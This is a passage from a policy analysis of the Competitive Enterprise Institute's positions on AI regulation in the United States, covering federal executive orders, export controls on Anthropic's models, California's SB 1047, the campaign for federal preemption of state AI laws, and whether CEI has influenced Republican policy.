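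Access to a model can reveal far more than the reports Biden required, yet CEI's tone was much milder than in 2023. The main difference is that companies could refuse, though how freely was open to doubt. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to give the government early access, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described the result as "awfully similar" to the system under Biden. The criteria were also classified. The Blaze reported the Atlantic Council's criticism that this secrecy, together with executive discretion, left a serious gap in accountability. In September, a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), asked Trump to publish the framework. Crews's worry therefore fitted the order well.

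AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of making a system pursue the goals its designers intend. Crews's larger theory is that the greater danger is "misalignment by design," meaning the deliberate fusion of government power with private AI companies. In the press release for his June 2026 paper, *CEI Report*, he said that a government that is "partner, funder, regulator, and customer simultaneously" will make AI serve political priorities instead of consumers.

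The paper *Welcome to the Machine* mainly attacks OpenAI's proposals for a new industrial policy, though Crews also criticizes Biden's initiatives and the White House's legislative framework. He argues that grants, procurement and standards boards favor a few large firms, which then have less reason to satisfy customers and more reason to please officials. He also argues that a later administration inherits the whole system. He would bar the federal government from subsidizing AI or directing its deployment, reduce agencies' own use of it, and leave risks to insurance, contracts and competition. His colleague Jeremy Nighohossian doesn't go as far. In *The government has no business in AI*, he opposes state-owned AI but thinks the government should "absolutely" use AI tools.

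Crews made the argument on OpenMarket in a two-part post, *Misalignment by design*, on 8 and 9 September. He wrote that AI makes it cheap to monitor, classify and predict the behavior of millions of people, so a government can act on its mistakes at a scale that was previously impossible. In the second part, he added that government funding is itself a form of regulation, because whoever finances AI will try to shape it. Much of this control takes the form of memoranda, grants and guidance, which he calls "regulatory dark matter."

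Crews gives good reasons to fear government misuse of AI, but he doesn't show that it is a greater danger than loss of control over the technology. He doesn't estimate how likely a technical failure is or how much damage it could do. The two dangers can also make each other worse, since a government that relies on AI for surveillance or weapons has more to lose if the system does something its designers did not intend.

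### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, a leading AI developer, a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no way to limit access to Americans, so it shut the affected models down for everyone. The government let a small set of vetted users back in on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls the episode the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

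Crews had anticipated much of this. The administration had just disclaimed licensing when it imposed a license requirement on one company by letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that the letter did not go through interagency review and that a Commerce official told Congress it did not have to. The vetted users closely resembled the "trusted partners" Crews had warned about.

But "coercion" describes this better than "fusion". Anthropic had to withdraw its most advanced models from customers and gained no privileges over its competitors. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, treated the administration's conduct toward the company as retaliation. That conduct also seems largely unplanned. In May, according to Platformer, some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models while others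 were trying to expand agencies' access to them. Ending subsidies, one of Crews's main remedies, would not have prevented the letter, because the government used its power over exports, but his proposed ban on directing private deployment might have.

The episode also does not show that the technical danger was imaginary. The government cited national security for the controls and lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the letter's legal basis was plausible and the facts were unclear.

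CEI seems to have said little or nothing about this. Crews's September posts criticize the Trump administration's research funding at length but never mention the export controls, which would have been a far more dramatic example of federal power over AI.

### The September accord and the late-2026 bills

There is also no clear sign that CEI responded to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in December in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor." CEI's earlier arguments could be used to support or oppose the accord, since Broughel preferred voluntary standards to mandates, while Crews feared this kind of arrangement between the government and a few large firms.

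Members of Congress had also introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Transformer's December article "The strongest AI bills yet" describes three major proposals that would each create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. CEI does not appear to have taken a public position on any of them, but it would probably object. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, which is the kind of licensing that Broughel and Melugin have opposed since 2023.

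The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which Crews would surely call entanglement. But it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Crews wants liability to replace much regulation, and he conceded in September that "we have been negligent" in developing it for harmful new technologies.

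## State AI bills, preemption and the evidence of influence on Republicans

CEI's writers usually want Congress to leave AI alone, but they do want it to pass a statute that preempts, or displaces, most state regulation of AI.

Melugin gave her reasons in a May 2025 post, *A light in the darkness*. She wrote that states had enacted or were considering about 1,000 AI bills, which she called a "regulatory hellscape" for American companies competing abroad. She doubted that state lawmakers had the expertise to predict where AI was going, "if anyone does." She preferred to let innovation proceed and then "address whatever problems actually materialize."

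In January 2026 she signed a coalition letter to Congress, which Americans for Prosperity (2026) published. The signers said that large firms may be able to absorb the cost of many different state laws but start-ups cannot, and that a few states could set the rules for the whole country.

That last worry seems to conflict with the complaint about a patchwork, because if every company follows California's rules everywhere, each has one strict set of rules instead of fifty. Both complaints can be true if several large states regulate different things or contradict one another, but neither Melugin's post nor the letter gives an example of two state laws that a company cannot obey at once.

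The figure of 1,000 also overstates the burden, because nobody has to comply with a pending bill. Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 AI bills that became law in 2025. It also cited the view of Dean Ball, a technology official in Trump's White House, that only a few dozen of the 1,000 were substantive regulation. In *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, CSIS found little evidence that state laws had slowed AI development much, though it expected fragmentation to become a bigger problem if Congress set no standard.

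CEI's argument that AI is a national business is stronger. Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied how Congress had handled earlier technologies and concluded that differing state laws are not usually enough to justify preemption. It found that the industry must also serve a truly national market, in which economies of scale outweigh the benefits of local choice. Developers of large models fit this description well, since they train a model once, at great expense, and sell it everywhere. Other uses of AI are more local. For example, New York City's 2021 law on auditing AI hiring tools, described in Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress*, mostly concerns jobs in New York.

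Defenders of state laws reply that states act because Congress has not. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, a state senator's article on the New York State Senate's website, quotes a Consumer Reports analyst who said Congress had "long abdicated its responsibility" for new harms to consumers and would now stop the states from dealing with them. This is a good reply to Melugin in particular, because waiting for problems to materialize makes sense only if somebody can respond when they do, and she praised a measure that would have stopped the states from responding with AI laws for ten years.

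### California's SB 1047

CEI appears to have written little or nothing specifically about Colorado's AI Act, California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Its part in the fight over an earlier California bill, SB 1047, is better documented.

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, and models with similar performance. The March 2024 version required developers to determine before training that they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to build a biological or nuclear weapon. It also required them to be able to shut a model down completely, to report safety incidents, and to submit safety certifications, signed under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. Fines could reach 10 percent of a model's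 development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

This account comes from a letter by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill (CalChamber, 2024). The Chamber complained of a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model for dangerous abilities before training it. An online aggregator of political positions cites the letter as evidence that CEI opposed the bill, but CEI is not among the eight organizations that signed it.

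Melugin did oppose the bill, though. In June 2024 she and nine others signed a letter to the legislature, which International Center for Law & Economics (2024) published, and she used her CEI title. The signers objected that developers would have to guarantee, before training, that nobody could misuse their models. This seems overstated. The signers note that the bill called this guarantee a "limited duty exemption," which suggests that a developer who could not give it would have faced more duties, not a ban on training.

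By then the bill applied only to models that also cost more than $100 million to train. The signers said this would penalize companies for investing more, and that a rival could escape regulation by training an equally powerful model six months later, when computing was cheaper. Any threshold based on cost does have that second problem. The objection about penalizing investment is awkward for CEI, because Broughel had recommended different requirements for firms of different sizes.

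The signers' objection about open-source models was stronger. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't shut down other people's copies or control how they modify them, so liability for later misuse could deter it from publishing. Start-ups that build on free models would then suffer even though the bill did not regulate them.

In September Melugin also signed an *Open Letter* (2024), headed by the Berkeley professors Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez, that asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. She is number 89 of 228 signers, just after four people from the Abundance Institute, a think tank that often works alongside CEI. Kohler and Klaus (2024) observed in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that AI researchers were divided. Yann LeCun signed the open letter, while Senator Scott Wiener's office named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among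 the bill's supporters.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. According to Fortune (2024), he objected that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, and he asked for a bill about high-risk uses instead. CalChamber had made a similar argument in March, but it was not in the June letter. Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies, which fits the June signers' warning that companies might leave, but he also pointed to 17 other AI bills he had recently signed. He had heard from far more powerful opponents than CEI, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), and Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists Nancy Pelosi among the critics. Newsom is also a Democrat, so his veto can't show whether CEI influenced Republicans.

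### The preemption campaign

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to President Trump's budget bill. Melugin's post about the moratorium ended with "good job, Congress!"

The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Melugin covered the vote in a more neutral article for the Washington Examiner, *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. She reported the objections of 40 state attorneys general and 35 California legislators, but interviewed only Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who supported the moratorium and had signed the June 2024 letter with her. She also quoted the provision, which barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The moratorium would have applied to laws on hiring, housing and government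 benefits as well as to laws on advanced models.

The Institute for Law & AI called the moratorium unprecedented, partly because Congress would have removed state rules without adopting any federal AI policy. It also cited a partial precedent that helps CEI's case, a 1978 law that barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services while reducing federal regulation of them. But airlines already had a federal regulator, and Congress had decided that competition would serve passengers better, whereas in 2025 it had made no comparable decision about AI.

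Senators narrowed the moratorium and tied it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was concerned about its effect on state laws protecting children's safety and privacy, and she agreed with Ted Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions. The deal collapsed, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*, and on 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal after the deal collapsed, but a handful of Republicans had made the measure impossible to pass. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that they argued it would endanger jobs, infringe on states' rights and allow deepfakes to spread.

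Trump tried again that autumn, asking Congress to put preemption into the annual defense bill. Reason (2025) reported opposition from Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy, and from Senators Blackburn and Josh Hawley. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill was not the best place for preemption.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. A president cannot override state laws by himself, as Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) points out. Trump therefore told the Justice Department to sue states and threatened to withhold broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws. In a press release, *AI Executive Order preempts state regulation, promotes US competitiveness*, Melugin asked Congress to write this approach into law.

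The letter she signed on 28 January 2026 was more modest than the moratorium. Its signers asked Congress to preempt "certain" AI-specific state laws for a limited period while Congress worked out a national framework. Existing laws of general application would stay in force. The signers did not specify which state laws to preempt or for how long.

Congress has still not passed anything of the kind. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026), it combined a three-year preemption of certain state laws with mandatory outside audits and reporting duties for developers of the most advanced models. State lawmakers opposed the preemption in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock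 (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for advanced AI, but thought its preemption clause was broad enough to make the whole bill harmful.

By December Trahan had revised her proposal. Her new version and the two other leading bills in Congress would all leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's article "The strongest AI bills yet." Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, so the preemption CEI wants, without new federal duties, now looks unlikely for some time. The administration can still challenge state laws in court. It has joined a lawsuit that blocked Colorado's AI Act, as Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported in June.

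### Preemption and federalism

Free-market groups usually like federalism because people and companies can leave a badly governed state, and other states can learn from its mistakes. Preemption removes that choice, and several conservatives recognized the conflict. Jim Harper of the American Enterprise Institute, who usually defends decentralized government, described himself at AEI as having been in the "mushy middle," and had earlier proposed using contracts to avoid burdensome state rules. In *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, Jipping and Malcolm (2025) hoped that Trump's approach would respect federalism.

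CEI answered in *Trump's AI order*, a post about the December order. The post closely resembles Crews's other work and concedes an "unavoidable tension" between protecting interstate commerce and preserving states as laboratories. On this view, states may experiment but may not obstruct trade across their borders.

This answer works for laws on how companies build large models, because a developer can't escape California's rules by moving to Texas if it still wants Californian customers. It is much weaker for laws on how a state's own agencies, landlords or employers use AI, and the moratorium that Melugin praised covered those laws too. The Constitution's commerce clause settles only whether Congress may preempt state laws, so CEI still has to show that Congress should.

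In its post, CEI worries more about what Congress would do next. It warns that Trump's order "does not so much deregulate AI as federalize it." CEI would accept the threat to broadband money only as a stopgap. It considers "clean preemption," with no new federal rules attached, the best outcome but "likely unattainable."

CEI's fear proved reasonable within months. In March 2026 Blackburn released a 391-page bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, and two days later the White House sent Congress its own framework. CEI attacked both in *Trump's AI plan clears the field — then occupies it*, objecting to new duties, reporting burdens and powers for federal agencies. CEI treats them as a single "Trump/Blackburn" plan, which is unfair to the White House. The White House framework was only four pages and differed from Blackburn's bill on copyright, developers' liability and the law protecting online platforms,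 according to National Law Review's *The White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* (2026).

The Carnegie study found that preemption laws have typically been bipartisan. Congress is most likely to act when supporters of regulation can strike a deal with an industry that fears many state rules more than one federal rule. CEI wants Congress to preempt the state rules without imposing a federal one. It says some federal provisions could be worse than the state laws they replace, so it may eventually have to choose between a patchwork of state laws and a federal regulator.

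### Has CEI influenced Republicans?

Republicans have adopted several policies that CEI favored, including the revocation of Biden's order and the December order against state laws. But showing that CEI influenced them would require evidence that they would have acted differently without it.

Joint letters are poor evidence of influence because a signature shows only what a group wanted and whom it worked with. Melugin was one of 43 signers of the January 2026 letter, alongside trade associations such as NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association. Six of the ten people who signed the June 2024 letter on SB 1047 also signed this one, so the letters partly reflect the same small circle of advocates. Even if Congress had done what the signers asked, nobody could have told which of them had influenced it.

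Regulatory filings show that a group made a request to officials, but anyone may file one. The White House had already opposed state regulation in its July action plan when Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025) asked its science office for preemption. Trump signed his December order 45 days after that request, but the timing is little evidence that the request influenced him.

Testimony is somewhat better evidence, because members of Congress choose the witnesses. But they often choose people who already agree with them, so an invitation shows that a group has access more than that it has persuaded anyone. A House subcommittee's March 2024 hearing on Biden's order had witnesses from R Street, the Abundance Institute and the libertarian Cato Institute, but apparently none from CEI. R Street's Thierer also testified in favor of preemption at the 2025 House hearing "AI at a Crossroads". Republicans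 seem to have turned to CEI's allies on AI more readily than to CEI.

The Justice Department has a copy of *Rules for Robots* on its server, but it is unclear why. Agencies post many documents that outsiders send them, so the copy doesn't show that an official agreed with Broughel or even read his paper. A Republican lawmaker or agency citing CEI's work as a reason for a decision would be much stronger evidence of influence.

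Staff who move into government can bring a think tank's ideas with them. Myron Ebell, who directed CEI's energy and environment work, led Trump's transition team for the Environmental Protection Agency in 2016. It is unclear whether anyone from CEI's technology group has made a similar move.

The order of events weakens the remaining evidence of CEI's influence, which is the match between its requests and Republican policy. OpenAI had asked the administration to preempt state AI laws by March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). The R Street Institute had proposed a "learning period moratorium" to Congress by the start of May. Melugin's post welcoming the House committee's text came after the text was written. CEI may have made the case privately before then, but its public support came late. Larger allies were also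 pushing for the same policy, including Americans for Tax Reform, in *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium*, and much of the technology industry.

Competition with China gave Republicans their own reason to agree. Lawfare quoted Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House committee that wrote the moratorium, as saying that America would lose its competitive position against China if it regulated like Europe or California. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, made much the same argument about the December order, according to Phillips-Robins and Bateman (2025). CEI used the argument too, but politicians could have reached it without a think tank.

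CEI's influence is easiest to judge in cases where it wanted something that the industry and the White House did not. The administration has backed AI export subsidies, a larger role for NIST and the 2023 merger guidelines, all of which CEI opposed. There are only a few such cases, and CEI may have helped to prevent something worse from its point of view, such as mandatory licensing in the June 2026 order. But Republicans seem to have followed CEI's advice mainly when larger groups gave the same advice.

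Many Republicans in the states did not follow it even then. Of the 219 AI bills that became law in 2025, 136 came from states Trump won in 2024. The White House has since put direct political pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah to discourage state AI laws, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).
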